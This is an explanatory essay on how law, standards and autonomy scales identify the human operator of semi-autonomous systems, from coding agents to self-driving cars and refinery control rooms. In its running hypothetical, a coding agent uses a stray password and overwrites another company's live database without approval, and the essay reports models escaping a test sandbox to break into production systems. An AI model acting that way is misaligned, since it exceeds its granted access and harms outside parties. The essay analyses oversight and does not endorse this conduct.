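# Who counts as the human operator of a partly autonomous agent

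## What the word "operator" has to settle

In everyday English, an operator is the person who runs a machine. That definition was usually easy to apply when machines such as cranes and lathes did nothing unless somebody worked the controls. Now some cars drive themselves, drones fly planned routes, and software agents (programs built on an AI model that take a goal and carry out many steps with tools such as a browser or a code editor) can work for hours without human input. A person still starts these systems, occasionally answers a question, or stops them. Laws, technical standards and company policies assign duties to "the operator", so somebody has to decide whether that person counts as one and what they then owe to others, and the answer varies by field.

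### One night's work by a coding agent

Suppose a developer at a software firm starts an agent on a code repository, the shared store of a project's files, at 11 pm and tells it to fix a faulty data import. By 7 am the agent has taken 400 actions, reading and editing files and running commands. Shortly before midnight, the developer answers a question from the agent by phone. At 3 am the agent asks whether a database it has found is only a test copy, but the developer is asleep and doesn't reply. The agent's settings let it continue without an answer, so it logs in with a password that a colleague had left in the repository and overwrites customer records in what turns out to be another company's live database.

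Most of this is ordinary practice. GitHub, the code-hosting company, documents a feature that lets a person approve or refuse its coding agent's requests, answer its questions or cancel its current work from a phone. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offers phone notifications when a long task needs a decision, and its cloud sessions keep running with the laptop closed. Harm to an outside company is also plausible. Segram (2026), in *Do You Know Who Pays If Your AI Agent Goes Rogue?*, recounts OpenAI's disclosure on July 21, 2026 that two of its models had escaped a sealed testing environment and broken into another company's production systems.

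Four hundred actions in eight hours is one every 72 seconds. The developer dealt with a single question. Who operated the agent?

### Four tests

Rules and arguments about operators tend to rest on one of four ideas. The short names used for them here are not legal terms.

Under the *control test*, the operator is whoever performs the task or can take it over in real time. The answer then depends on what "can" means. The developer's phone had a cancel button on it all night, so in one sense the developer could have taken over at any point. But a sleeping person cannot take over within 72 seconds. On this stricter reading, the developer was the operator for only a few minutes around midnight, which is awkward because it means nobody was the operator when the damage happened.

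Under the *supervision test*, the operator is whoever has the job of watching the system and stepping in, so the firm's duty roster matters more than its software. If a night engineer's written duties included agent runs, that engineer was the operator, even if they never looked. With GitHub's feature, the engineer would have been unable to carry out that duty, because only the account that started a session can view it or send it commands remotely. If the firm gave nobody the job, either it fell to the developer by default or there was no operator.

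Under the *engagement test*, the operator is whoever starts the system, and that is plainly the developer. *CA AB1777*, a California Legislature bill on autonomous vehicles from the 2023–2024 session, uses wording of this form. It defines the operator as the person in the driver's seat or, if the seat is empty, whoever "causes the autonomous technology to engage". The test is attractive because it nearly always gives an answer. But pressing start may be the least important thing anyone did, and the answer is less meaningful when a timer or another program starts the system.

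Under the last test, the *organisation test*, the operator is the organisation that owns the system or holds the permit for it, rather than an individual. A firm needs no permit to run a coding agent, so the test depends on ownership, which is split. The AI company owns the model, while the developer's employer pays for the account and owns the repository. In one of Anthropic's cloud sessions, the commands run by default on infrastructure that Anthropic manages. The employer still seems the most natural choice, because it decides whether its staff may work this way. On GitHub, for example, if the developer's licence comes from an organisation, an owner of that organisation must enable the relevant policy before anyone can steer a session from a phone, and the policy is unconfigured by default.

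So, depending on the test, the operator during the same eight hours can be the developer, the night engineer, the employer or nobody. The tests can also overlap in practice. CMS's *Regulating high-risk AI* reports that a 2020 European Parliament proposal referred to any "natural or legal person" with "a degree of control over a risk". Under that wording, a company can pass something close to the control test without using the agent directly.

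### What a supervisor does

Decades before there were coding agents, engineers described this kind of work as supervisory control, in which a person sets goals and monitors while a computer carries out the moment-to-moment control. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, explain the name by analogy with an office, where a supervisor gives general directives and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. In the strict sense, the computer acts on new information by itself, with only blanket authorisation from the person. In the looser sense, it only translates commands into detailed actions, or raw data into a summary. The overnight run is supervisory control in the strict sense, and so is the work of a lift attendant in their report, who sees a passenger coming and presses "door open" to override the automatic closing.

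The engineer Thomas Sheridan broke the human's part into functions, and the list has lasted. Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, has the person plan, teach the computer (that is, give it commands), monitor it, discover when it fails or finishes, intervene, and learn from the experience. The report with Hennessy, from the same year, has five steps, with "instructing" in place of "teaching" and no separate step for discovering failure:

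- *Planning* is deciding what to hand to the computer and when to shut it down.
- *Teaching* is putting the plan into the computer in a form it can carry out.
- *Monitoring* is watching the automatic operation and making small adjustments while it continues.
- *Intervening* is breaking into the automatic operation, to stop one task and start another or to deal with an emergency by hand.
- *Learning* is drawing on the experience to plan better.

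Monitoring repeats in very short cycles, intervening and new instruction in longer ones, and learning and new planning in the longest. The developer did the planning and teaching at 11 pm. The answer from the phone was a small adjustment, or at most a new instruction, and hardly an intervention in the sense above. Monitoring stopped at about midnight, and no one intervened.

The developer was not necessarily wrong to leave the agent unwatched. Sheridan and Hennessy point out that the supervisor of a complex, semi-autonomous system cannot be aware of everything happening in it, and might not be able to weigh all the relevant factors even with full information. They recommend designing the system to, among other things, alert the person to conditions that may need attention. The agent did raise the matter that counted, but it did so at 3 am with someone who had no clear duty to be awake, and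 then proceeded anyway. A developer whose last thirty runs went well will probably go to bed, since, as Sheridan and Hennessy also observe, operators act on how trustworthy a system seems, whatever its real reliability.

Every function on Sheridan's list serves the task, even learning, which is there to improve the next plan. The list describes well how a person gets sound work out of a machine, but no item on it concerns the company whose records are gone.

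### In, on and out of the loop

Policy debates mostly use a rougher vocabulary, in which the "loop" is the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. *Losing Humanity* (2012), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, defines three positions a human can have in relation to a weapon's loop. With a human *in the loop*, the robot selects targets and uses force only on a human command. With a human *on the loop*, the robot selects targets and uses force under the oversight of a person who can override it. With the human *out of the loop*, it does both without any human input or interaction. The report adds that a weapon with a human nominally on the loop is effectively out of the loop if supervision is very limited, a qualification that carries over well to software.

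Civilian definitions do not quite match. *Human Agency and Oversight*, a web page presenting the European Union expert group's definitions, defines "in the loop" as the ability to intervene in every decision cycle, which it says is neither possible nor desirable in many cases. Its definition of "on the loop" covers intervention during the system's design and monitoring during its operation.

By the weapons definitions, the developer was in the loop for any action that had to wait for the midnight answer, on the loop while awake with the phone in reach, and effectively out of it by 3 am. That is a fair description of the night, but it depends on what the loop is taken to include. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, a law journal article by a US Army lawyer, makes this point with adaptive cruise control. If the loop is the whole business of driving, including the choice to switch the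 system on, the driver is in it. If it is only the management of speed and distance, the same driver is on it. Similarly, the developer is in the loop if it covers the whole job, from the evening's instruction to the morning's review, but nearly absent if each of the 400 actions has its own loop.

People who agree on the facts can therefore disagree on the label. DiNapoli notes that Anders Fogh Rasmussen, the former NATO secretary general, regards a human who gives only an initial order as out of the loop. Under the engagement test, that same human would be the operator. DiNapoli also complains that the phrase sets no threshold for how good the human's involvement has to be, and he wants the US Department of Defense to replace it with a standard of "meaningful human control" over targeting. His complaint seems right. Loop language can describe a person's role at a given moment, but that is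 not enough to identify the operator. Ranked scales of autonomy are meant to describe the human's part more exactly.

### When duties arise

Looking for one operator for the whole night may be part of the difficulty, because what a person can usefully do changes during the night. Duties can arise at four moments.

*Before the start*, someone chooses the task, limits what the agent can reach, and decides whether to leave it alone. The password should not have been in the repository, and both the instruction and the setting that let the agent proceed without an answer were choices. Tech Policy Press' *When AI agents fail people ask the wrong question about why* argues that if nobody can formally specify the expected outcome, the instruction grants a licence rather than defining a task. Most open-ended use of agents would then be licensing. That standard is surely too strict as a general rule,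 because few instructions between colleagues would meet it. But "get the import working" leaves the means open, and the looser the instruction, the more depends on the limits placed on the agent.

*While the system runs*, the duty is to watch it, or make sure that someone else does, and to be reachable for questions. *When a person intervenes*, they have a duty to do so carefully, even if they are a passer-by who had no duty to watch. Approving an action after a two-second glance at a small screen can do more harm than not responding, and stopping an agent halfway through a database change may leave the data worse off than letting it finish. *After harm*, somebody has to halt the agent, keep the logs, tell the other company and help repair the records. The developer will probably be the first to know, while the employer has the money and authority to fix the damage.

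Other writers divide the time differently. Tsamados et al. (2024) use a framework that maps human control before, during and after deployment, and concentrate on the middle phase. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, name three practices for overseeing agents: real-time monitoring, steering and post-hoc auditing. Their distinction between monitoring and steering is useful because different people can do each. Harm should also be treated as a separate moment, since it may come to light while the agent is still working.

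Spreading duties over several people can weaken each person's sense of responsibility. Sheridan's *Automation* lists "diffusion and abandonment of responsibility" among the forms of alienation that automation can bring. For example, the developer may assume that the night engineer is watching the agent, while the engineer assumes that the agent will ask for input.

### The same word for a different party

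AI companies use "operator" in a different sense. Anthropic's constitution for Claude (January 2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, recognises three kinds of "principal": Anthropic itself, operators, and end users, who are the people typing to the model. Frazier (2026), in *Interpreting Claude's Constitution*, quotes the definition of operators as companies and individuals who reach the model through Anthropic's programming interface, "typically to build products and services".

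If the developer's firm had built its coding agent on Claude, the firm would be the operator in this sense and the developer a user, even though the developer started the run, answered the question and could cancel it. One party can fill both roles, as when a lone programmer builds a tool on the interface and then uses it. Operators in Anthropic's sense accept its usage policies and, by doing so, take responsibility for appropriate use on their own platform. They make that promise to Anthropic, and whether the company with the ruined database could rely on it is a separate question.

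Related terms also vary in meaning. EU law has its own definitions of "operator" and "deployer". *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) uses "supervision" to cover both oversight and control, so the control test and the supervision test would both fall under it. A statement about what "the operator" must do is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition applies.

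### Operating, paying and being at fault

Defining "operator" does not settle who is liable or who is morally to blame. Being the operator means holding a role. A person is liable if the law can make them pay or can punish them, and morally to blame if they did wrong without a good excuse. The same person is often all three, which is why people confuse these categories, but the overnight run shows how they can differ. An employer may have to pay for an employee's carelessness on the job without having been careless itself. The colleague who left the password in the repository operated nothing that night but may deserve more blame than anyone. The developer could be the operator by three of the four tests and still have a decent excuse if the agent's documentation had said that it would stop and wait for an answer.

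In the OpenAI incident that Segram describes, the company was testing its own models, so it is the obvious operator under the organisation test. Any employee who started or watched the testing was presumably acting for the company. Segram's question is which humans will have to pay when a model misbehaves.

The opposite mistake is to blame someone just because they were the operator. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) finds that arrangements placing a person within an automated process can fail in ways that person often can't control. It faults UK and EU legal frameworks for focusing on certain set-ups that may not achieve their legal purpose, and warns against "scapegoating" the human. If a developer's only contact with the agent after 11 pm was one question on a phone screen, an incident report could easily name them, even though they may have been unable to prevent what happened.

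## How levels-of-autonomy scales describe the human

A levels-of-autonomy scale ranks systems by how much they do without a person. Engineers drew up the best-known early one in 1978 for undersea machines, the car industry has had its own since 2014, and in 2026 alone researchers published several for software agents. A level describes a machine, but it also implies something about the person's role, such as whether they drive, watch, answer questions or may sleep. If the scales described that role well enough, a regulator could identify the operator from the system's level, and nobody would need to argue over the control test and its rivals.

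### Ten levels for undersea work

Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978) reviews how people control underwater vehicles from a distance, especially the vehicles' mechanical arms and sensors. Its ten-level scale classifies a single decision by who chooses the action, who carries it out and who is told about it.

At Level 1 the human does everything. At Level 2 the computer offers a set of options, at Level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at Level 4 it recommends one, but the human still has to act. At Level 5 the computer carries out its recommendation if the human approves. At Level 6 it gives the human a limited time to object and then goes ahead. At Levels 7 to 9 the human only receives reports of what has happened. The computer always sends them at Level 7, sends them on request at Level 8, and decides whether to send them at Level 9. At Level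 10 the computer acts and ignores the human.

The important difference for the overnight coding run is that an agent at Level 6 can take silence as consent, while at Level 5 it needs a yes. The agent's midnight question belongs at Level 5, assuming the agent waited for the reply. Its 3 am question belongs at Level 6, because the settings let it carry on when no reply came. The harm came from that setting, which let the agent take a sleeping person's silence as consent. Most of the other 400 actions belong at Level 8, because the developer could look them up in a log. The run therefore covers at least three levels.

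Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, argued that automation changes what people do rather than merely replacing it. They rated four stages of a task separately: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system can be almost fully automatic at one stage and manual at another. The coding agent was highly automatic at all four, so the revision adds little to a description of that night. It is more useful for deciding how the firm should have set the agent up. The firm could have let the agent read and analyse files until morning but required somebody to approve any change to a system outside the repository before the agent made it.

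Neither version specifies who the human is. "The human" in the ten levels could be the developer, the night engineer or whoever was holding the phone. Sheridan doesn't seem to have expected people to rely much on the list, and remarked in 2000 that they had taken the published descriptions surprisingly seriously.

### Six levels for cars

The car industry's scale is J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by SAE International, an association of engineers that writes voluntary standards. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes a technically equivalent edition under the same title. The April 2021 text is under revision. According to the project page for the standard at DIN, the German standards institute, the work began in August 2023 and the new version is a committee draft.

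The levels depend on three terms:

- *The driving task* (formally the "dynamic driving task") is what a driver does in real time: steering, accelerating and braking, watching for objects and events, responding to them, planning manoeuvres and signalling. Choosing where and when to travel is not part of it.
- *The operational design domain* is the set of conditions for which the maker designed the system, such as motorways in fair weather or one district of a city.
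- *Fallback* is the response when the system fails or leaves those conditions. The person either takes over the driving or brings the vehicle to a "minimal risk condition", meaning a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. A system that handles its own fallback does so by reaching such a stop.

| Level | What the system does while engaged | What SAE expects of the person |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no driving automation | Warnings or momentary emergency help at most | Drives throughout |
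| 1, driver assistance | Steers or controls speed, but not both | Does the rest and supervises the system |
| 2, partial | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road, responds to events and supervises the system |
| 3, conditional | Performs the whole driving task within its design conditions | Need not supervise, but must take over when the system asks or the vehicle evidently fails |
| 4, high | Performs the whole driving task and the fallback within its design conditions | Nothing; anyone on board is a passenger |
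| 5, full | Does the same wherever a human driver reasonably could | Nothing; anyone on board is a passenger |

SAE International uses the term "automated driving system" only for Levels 3 to 5. At Level 2 the person has to monitor, while at Level 3 they only have to be "receptive". SAE International illustrates the difference with a fire alarm, which people can notice ringing without having monitored it. After alerting the person to take over, a Level 3 system keeps driving for at least several seconds to allow an orderly handover. A Level 4 system must be able to handle the situation even if nobody responds.

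J3016 covers only road vehicles, so the coding agent has no SAE level, but the comparison helps explain what went wrong. If the agent's instructions required the developer to stay reachable, the run resembles Level 3, and the person who should have been ready to take over had gone to bed. If the agent was instructed to expect no answer, the run resembles Level 4, and the agent should have stopped safely when it could not tell whose database it had found. Even some vehicles with Level 3 systems stop in their lane with the hazard lights on when the person doesn't respond, whereas the coding agent's settings let it continue.

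### Roles apart from the levels

The levels describe systems, and J3016 describes people with a separate set of five roles. A *driver* performs some or all of the driving task or the fallback in real time. A *passenger* is on board but has no part in operating the vehicle. A *fallback-ready user* is the person who must be able to take over from a Level 3 system. The other two roles, the *remote assistant* and the *driverless operation dispatcher*, exist only when a vehicle runs without a driver. The roles don't overlap, but one person can move through several on a single trip.

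A remote assistant gives a vehicle information or advice when it can't handle a situation. In one of SAE's examples, a vehicle stops for an object in its lane, and the assistant looks through the vehicle's cameras, sees an empty bag and tells the vehicle to proceed. A remote driver performs some or all of the driving task in real time and counts as a driver wherever they are, including in the back seat.

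A vehicle's level can depend on whether a remote person steers it or only instructs it. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the J3016 committee, gave Brooke and Visnic, two editors at SAE's media arm, the example of a driverless vehicle stuck behind a double-parked car, where passing means crossing into the opposite lane. The vehicle is Level 3 if a person in the operations centre steers it round with a joystick, and Level 4 if the person sends instructions and the vehicle carries out the manoeuvre itself, although the two would look the same to a bystander.

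The boundary is not always clear. *Taxonomy on Remote Human Input Systems* (2021) points out that classifying objects is part of the driving task, which the automated system has to perform itself, so strictly speaking a remote assistant can't supply a classification. Yet identifying the empty bag looks very much like classifying an object. Presumably it counts as assistance because the vehicle receives only permission to proceed and still does the driving.

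In 2022 the automated-vehicle vocabulary published by BSI, Britain's standards body, defined remote driving much as SAE does. BSI (2023) widened the definition to include monitoring the road from beyond line of sight "with a view to immediate and safety-critical intervention". Someone who watches a Level 3 vehicle from an office, ready to step in, would be a remote driver under that wording, but under SAE's they become one only when they take over. The change moved the British definition from something like the control test towards the supervision test.

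The dispatcher is the J3016 role closest to the engagement test. In J3016, dispatching a vehicle means putting it into driverless service by engaging the automated system. The dispatcher's listed jobs, checking that the vehicle is ready and deciding whether to engage the system, come before the trip. In these terms, the developer was a dispatcher at 11 pm and something like a remote assistant at midnight. The developer's role at 3 am again depends on the instructions. If they were supposed to be reachable, they were a remote fallback-ready user who was asleep, and otherwise they were still only the dispatcher.

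SAE International accepts that operating a vehicle implies an operator, but it deliberately neither defines nor uses the word, so none of these people is "the operator". It warns that "operator" and "driver" may have their own legal meanings. It also strongly discourages speaking loosely about who has "control", because "actual physical control" and "ability to control" can mean different things in law. This warning applies to the control test, whose result for the overnight run changed with the meaning of "can take over".

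### What J3016 says about its own legal force

In J3016, SAE International describes its levels of driving automation as "descriptive and informative, rather than normative, and technical rather than legal". The document imposes no requirements, and a vehicle's level alone is not grounds for calling it unsafe or "non-compliant". But one of the document's stated purposes is to help settle questions of scope in laws and regulations. The levels also have partly legal origins, because SAE largely adopted them from a 2013 German report on the legal consequences of vehicle automation and added a sixth.

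The manufacturer assigns the level. According to SAE International, no test or set of tests can conclusively verify it, because the level depends on what the manufacturer intended the system and its user to do. Their actual behavior doesn't change the level or the user's role. A person in the driver's seat who improperly falls asleep during Level 3 driving is still the fallback-ready user, and a driver who ignores the road while cruise control is on is still the driver.

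Setting the level by what the maker intends makes sense in a classification, since a feature should not change category when someone falls asleep, but it produces an odd result for test vehicles. A prototype intended to be Level 4 stays Level 4 even when a test driver has to supervise it on public roads and intervene if necessary. Anyone who relied on the level alone would mistake that test driver for a passenger.

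### Five roles for the user of a software agent

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, put the human at the centre of their scale. They define autonomy as how far an agent's makers design it to work without user involvement, and they rank agents by the role left to the user. At each level the user keeps different controls:

- *Level 1, operator.* The user makes the long-term plan and takes most of the decisions. The agent helps on demand, and anything it proposes waits for approval.
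- *Level 2, collaborator.* Both plan and both work. The user can edit the plan directly and take over the agent's part at any time.
- *Level 3, consultant.* The agent leads and asks for advice. The user can pause it and request changes by message, but may have no means of taking over the work.
- *Level 4, approver.* The agent contacts the user only when it is stuck, lacks something such as a password, or needs a consequential action signed off. The user may be able to list in advance the actions that need approval.
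- *Level 5, observer.* The user can read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch.

Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from capability and agency, which people often confuse with it. Capability is how well the agent does its tasks, and a very capable agent can still have low autonomy if it must consult its user before every step. Agency, in their sense, depends largely on which tools the agent can use. An agent that has only a calculator but runs all day without supervision has low agency and high autonomy.

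On this scale, the overnight run looks at first like Level 4, since the agent interrupted the developer only with occasional questions. From 3 am it behaved like a Level 5 agent, which works around whatever blocks it. It found a password itself, although supplying credentials is one of the few jobs left to the approver at Level 4. The developer still had more control than a Level 5 user, because they could have used the phone to answer questions as well as to cancel the work.

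Level 4 also depends on the agent knowing when to ask, which Feng and colleagues list as an open problem. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), the agents sent emails, ran commands and managed files by themselves, but could not reliably tell when to defer to their owners. The paper places them at Level 2 on a different scale, by Mirsky (2025). On that scale, a Level 2 agent can carry out well-defined sub-tasks alone, while a Level 3 agent can also recognise a situation beyond its competence and hand control to a human. The coding agent did a little better than Level 2, since it noticed that the database was doubtful, but it didn't hand control to a human.

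### "Operator" at opposite ends

Feng and colleagues call the most hands-on user on their scale the "operator". Under the California bill AB1777, the term has a nearly opposite use, since it can apply to someone who only starts the system. A person who presses start and goes to bed is an operator under the bill, but Feng and colleagues would call that person an approver or an observer.

They use the term "user" for the entity, human or AI, that issues the initial request for the agent's services. Follow-up questions don't count as initial requests, so the coding agent did not become the developer's user by asking about the database. But if it had passed the database work to a second agent, it would have been that agent's user, and the user at the moment of harm would have been a program. An engagement test based on this definition would also need a rule for tracing the request back to a human.

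Other role names also refer to the AI on one scale and the human on another. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria for agents, includes a scale by Morris and colleagues (2023) on which the AI is the "consultant" at Level 2 and acts only when a human invokes it. On Feng and colleagues' scale, the user is the consultant at Level 3 and the agent leads. They rate OpenAI's Operator as a Level 2 agent, so the person using it is a collaborator.

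### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose applying their levels through *autonomy certificates*. A certificate would state the highest level at which an agent may run, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. The company that builds the agent would submit a working copy and an "autonomy case", a set of arguments and evidence that the agent stays at or below a certain level. An outside body would run its own private tests and either issue the certificate or ask for changes. That body could be a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, a nonprofit such as METR, or a company.

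One proposed way to find an agent's level is an "assisted evaluation". The agent first attempts a set of tasks with no help. If its success rate reaches a chosen threshold, it is Level 5. If not, a standby user adds the kind of help typical of Level 4, then Level 3 and so on, until the agent reaches the threshold. The agent's level therefore reflects the least user involvement it needed to pass.

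This procedure fits badly with the paper's own separation of autonomy from capability. An agent that makes many mistakes but never stops for permission would need a lot of help to pass, so it would seem to get a low level, yet it would still act without asking if left running overnight. Whether the agent waits for permission matters more for judging who was in charge than whether it succeeds.

The certificate itself is a better idea, partly because it lapses when circumstances change. Feng and colleagues say, for example, that it would need renewal if the agent were given a new tool that can manipulate a database. Nobody installed such a tool in the overnight run, but the agent gained the equivalent when it found a password in a file. A certificate issued beforehand could not have accounted for that unless the tests had included stray passwords. A certificate would also bind only the agent's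 maker, so the developer's firm could still run a certified agent with nobody awake to answer it.

### Agent scales from 2026

Some newer scales are meant to cover responsibility as well. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) ranks agents by "allowed autonomy", the level of accountability that an organisation is willing to assume for an agent. Each of its five levels has a human role, human tasks and an "accountability implication". The levels' informal labels are, in order, "hands on", "instructions on", "eyes on", "mind on" and "mind off". At the third level, each action needs approval, a way to reverse it or a way to limit the damage. At the fourth, the agent pursues open-ended goals by itself within set constraints. The overnight run resembles the fourth level, but the only person involved was asleep and nobody had set the constraint that mattered.

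By this measure the employer chooses the level, which makes the scale similar to the organisation test. But an organisation's willingness to be accountable cannot determine what it owes to outsiders, such as the company with the ruined records, who never agreed to the level.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on AI systems that build, defend and test software, returns to the 2000 model and sets a maximum level for each class of action. It also separates three human roles that discussions of oversight usually merge, and it does not count a human operator as oversight if that person can't meet the conditions for it, which would exclude a sleeping developer. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) adapts Feng and colleagues' levels and adds a second scale for how far the agent's actions reach. It notes that whether an action can be undone depends on the action and what it would take to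 reverse it, regardless of who approved it. The customer records would have been just as hard to restore if the developer had been awake at 3 am and approved the action.

According to Tech Jack Solutions' *UK's Four Top Regulators Map Oversight Future Across Five Autonomy Levels*, the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, a body shared by four British regulators, published a non-binding foresight paper on March 31, 2026 that is built around five levels of agent autonomy.

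### One number for a whole run

Critics have long objected that a level treats autonomy as fixed when it changes. A 2012 task force advising the US Department of Defense reviewed many of the studies the department had funded on levels of autonomy and found them "not particularly helpful" for design. As quoted in *Current Advancements on Autonomous Mission Planning and Management Systems* (2020), the task force complained that the levels imply that a vehicle can operate at one level for an entire mission, and that they focus attention on the machine rather than on the human and machine together. It told the department to abandon the levels.

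This objection is weaker against J3016 than it looks, because J3016 assigns the level to whichever feature is engaged at the time. One car can offer cruise control at Level 1, a traffic-jam system at Level 3 and automated parking at Level 4. A careful user of J3016 would therefore describe a trip as a sequence of levels and roles. This works because a car's features switch on and off at identifiable moments, and the person in the seat usually has to do something at each change.

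A software agent often has no such moments. The overnight agent ran with the same settings from 11 pm to 7 am, but the developer's role changed because they fell asleep and because the agent reached a different kind of decision. Calling the whole run Level 4 would hide both changes. One remedy is to set levels for individual actions, as *Builder, Defender, Breaker* does. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people can't approve every action in a long run, and similarly recommends human decisions at defined points, chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is. It also recommends that builders relax approval requirements as an agent proves reliable, "rather than setting autonomy levels statically".

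Another weakness of a single ranking, according to Shneiderman (2020) in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, is that it can only represent cases where more automation means less human control. He proposes measuring the two separately and aiming for high levels of both. The coding agent could have had both if the firm had blocked every connection to outside systems. It could have taken all 400 actions without help, while people still controlled its outside access, which turned out to be what mattered. On Sheridan and Verplank's list, that safer run would have had much the same levels as the harmful one.

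Defenders of the scales can answer much of this criticism. Wickens (2017) replied to David Kaber in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, arguing that simplifying parts of the model and elaborating others would meet some of the concerns about its usefulness in design. Wendling defended J3016 to Brooke and Visnic as "a convention" that could have been different but is comprehensive and coherent. She added that people couldn't have these arguments without it. She also rejected in-between labels such as "Level 2-plus". A person in the driver's seat needs to know whether they have to watch the road, and a maker that advertises Level 3 while selling Level 2 risks serious liability.

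Her last point seems right, and it is the best argument for levels. Sharp boundaries make it easier to give people clear instructions. If the developer's firm could have said "this is a Level 3 run, so keep your phone on", the developer would have known what to do. A profile with a dozen ratings might describe the agent better but be much harder to act on at bedtime.

### A level is not yet a duty

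Even an accurate level would not establish who has to do what. Under J3016, a fallback-ready user is expected to respond to a request in good time, but the document is voluntary and cannot oblige anyone to respond. It also doesn't specify who fills that role. This is seldom a problem for a car, since at Level 3 the fallback-ready user is normally the person in the driver's seat. A coding agent has no equivalent position, so its question could go to the developer, the night engineer or a shared inbox.

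*From Tool to Agent* (2026) observes that most work on agent autonomy concentrates on the agent and its immediate user, who may not have chosen the level of autonomy, benefit from the agent's use or carry institutional responsibility for what it does. If an employer sets every agent to continue when nobody answers its requests for approval, a developer who starts an overnight run is called the approver but has less power than the word suggests. Engin and Hand (2025), in *Toward Adaptive Categories*, argue that fixed categories such as autonomy levels are no longer sufficient on their own, and propose tracking decision authority, autonomy and accountability as separate dimensions. For the overnight run, this would at least show that the employer held the authority, the agent had the autonomy and nobody had clearly accepted the accountability.

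Defenders of these scales reply that the scales were never meant to assign duties, and that rule-makers need a common vocabulary before they can assign any. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Levels of Autonomy* argues that without a shared framework for agents, it is hard to decide which controls a system needs or to explain its risks to boards, regulators and insurers. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts Feng and colleagues' five levels, requires stricter governance as the level rises, and cites J3016 as evidence that a scale can serve as a basis for regulation.

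This reply is correct but limited. A law can require whoever sits in the driver's seat of a Level 3 car to respond to a request to take over, and the level is then a useful part of the rule. But the law, not the level, sets the duty and identifies the person who has it. Some governments have started with duties and people in their rules for agents. The Australian Government's technical standard for its own agencies requires them to identify and assign responsibilities for agents, as well as human accountability for the decisions that result. Under a rule like that, the developer's firm would have had to decide before 11 pm who would answer the agent's questions at 3 am, whatever level it gave the agent.

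## Industrial operators: control rooms and self-driving machinery

An oil refinery runs all night, so its owner has always had to decide who is in charge overnight. That person has a shift, a desk in a control room and usually the job title "operator", so it is clear who the operator is. But the industry has learned from accidents that naming an operator achieves little if nobody could do the job as designed. New European Union rules for self-driving machinery address the same problem by telling manufacturers what a machine must provide to the person who supervises it.

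### A shift in the control room

Much of a refinery runs on control loops. In each loop, a sensor measures a quantity, such as the level of liquid in a vessel, and a controller compares it with a *set point*, the value the operator wants. If the level is too high, the controller opens the outlet valve a little further. The operator chooses the set points and the controllers make constant small adjustments, which is supervisory control in the strict sense.

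When a reading leaves its normal range, an alarm sounds. ISA-18.2, the International Society of Automation's alarm standard, uses the word "alarm" only for signals that require a timely response. The operator might change a set point, send a colleague to look at the valve, or switch the loop to manual and position the valve directly.

A separate shutdown system backs up the operator. It normally has its own sensors, logic and valves, so that a fault in the ordinary controls can't disable it. Suppose a vessel is filling by one percentage point a minute, with an alarm at 80% and an automatic shutdown, or "trip", at 95%. The operator has 15 minutes from the alarm to find the cause and correct it. If the level reaches 95%, the shutdown system cuts off the feed without human approval.

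The operator meets the supervision test throughout the shift, but meets the control test only while there is time to act. The trip, an automatic shutdown, exists because that time can run out. The overnight coding agent's 3 am question was something like an alarm, but the agent had no automatic shutdown.

### Milford Haven, 24 July 1994

In 1994, lightning started a fire at the Texaco refinery near Milford Haven in Wales, and the storm disturbed several of its units. Staff shut down most of the affected plant but kept running the catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into petrol and lighter products. It exploded about five hours after the trouble began. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, published its investigation in 1997.

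The investigators traced the explosion to a vessel that kept filling with liquid while its outlet valve was shut. The control system showed the valve as open. Once the vessel was full, liquid flowed through the pressure relief system towards the flare, which burns off surplus gas. It overfilled a drum meant to catch stray liquid and surged into the drum's outlet pipe, which broke. About 20 tonnes of flammable hydrocarbons escaped and ignited. Twenty-six people suffered minor injuries and nobody died.

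In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, the two control room operators faced 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. They couldn't rely on the alarm priorities to choose which to deal with first, because the system's designers had marked 87% of its 2,040 alarms as high priority. The screens showed sections of the plant separately, with no overview comparing how much liquid was entering with how much was leaving. Such a comparison might have revealed that the vessel was filling, despite the wrong valve reading.

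HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a short case study, assigns each failing to an area of management. It puts the faulty valve reading under maintenance, and the excess of alarms and the poor graphics under control room design. The company had also modified the plant without assessing the possible consequences, which the study puts under procedures for plant changes.

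One item on the list, the attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down, does look like the operators' own mistake. People who can't understand what a plant is doing should arguably stop it. But HSE lists this item under emergency procedures and training, and the 1997 report found that the operators' training had not prepared them for a long and stressful upset. The report called for clear guidance on when to shut a plant down and recommended that ultimate plant safety should not depend on an operator's response to a control system alarm.

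### How many alarms one person can handle

IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional body, draws one lesson from Milford Haven that a plant should have no more alarms than its control board operator can effectively monitor. Later guidance in EEMUA 191, an alarm guide first published in 1999 by an association of industrial equipment users, gives figures. In steady operation, an average of less than one alarm in ten minutes is very likely to be acceptable, and more than one a minute is very likely to be unacceptable. In the ten minutes after a major upset, fewer than ten alarms should be manageable, while more than 100 are definitely excessive.

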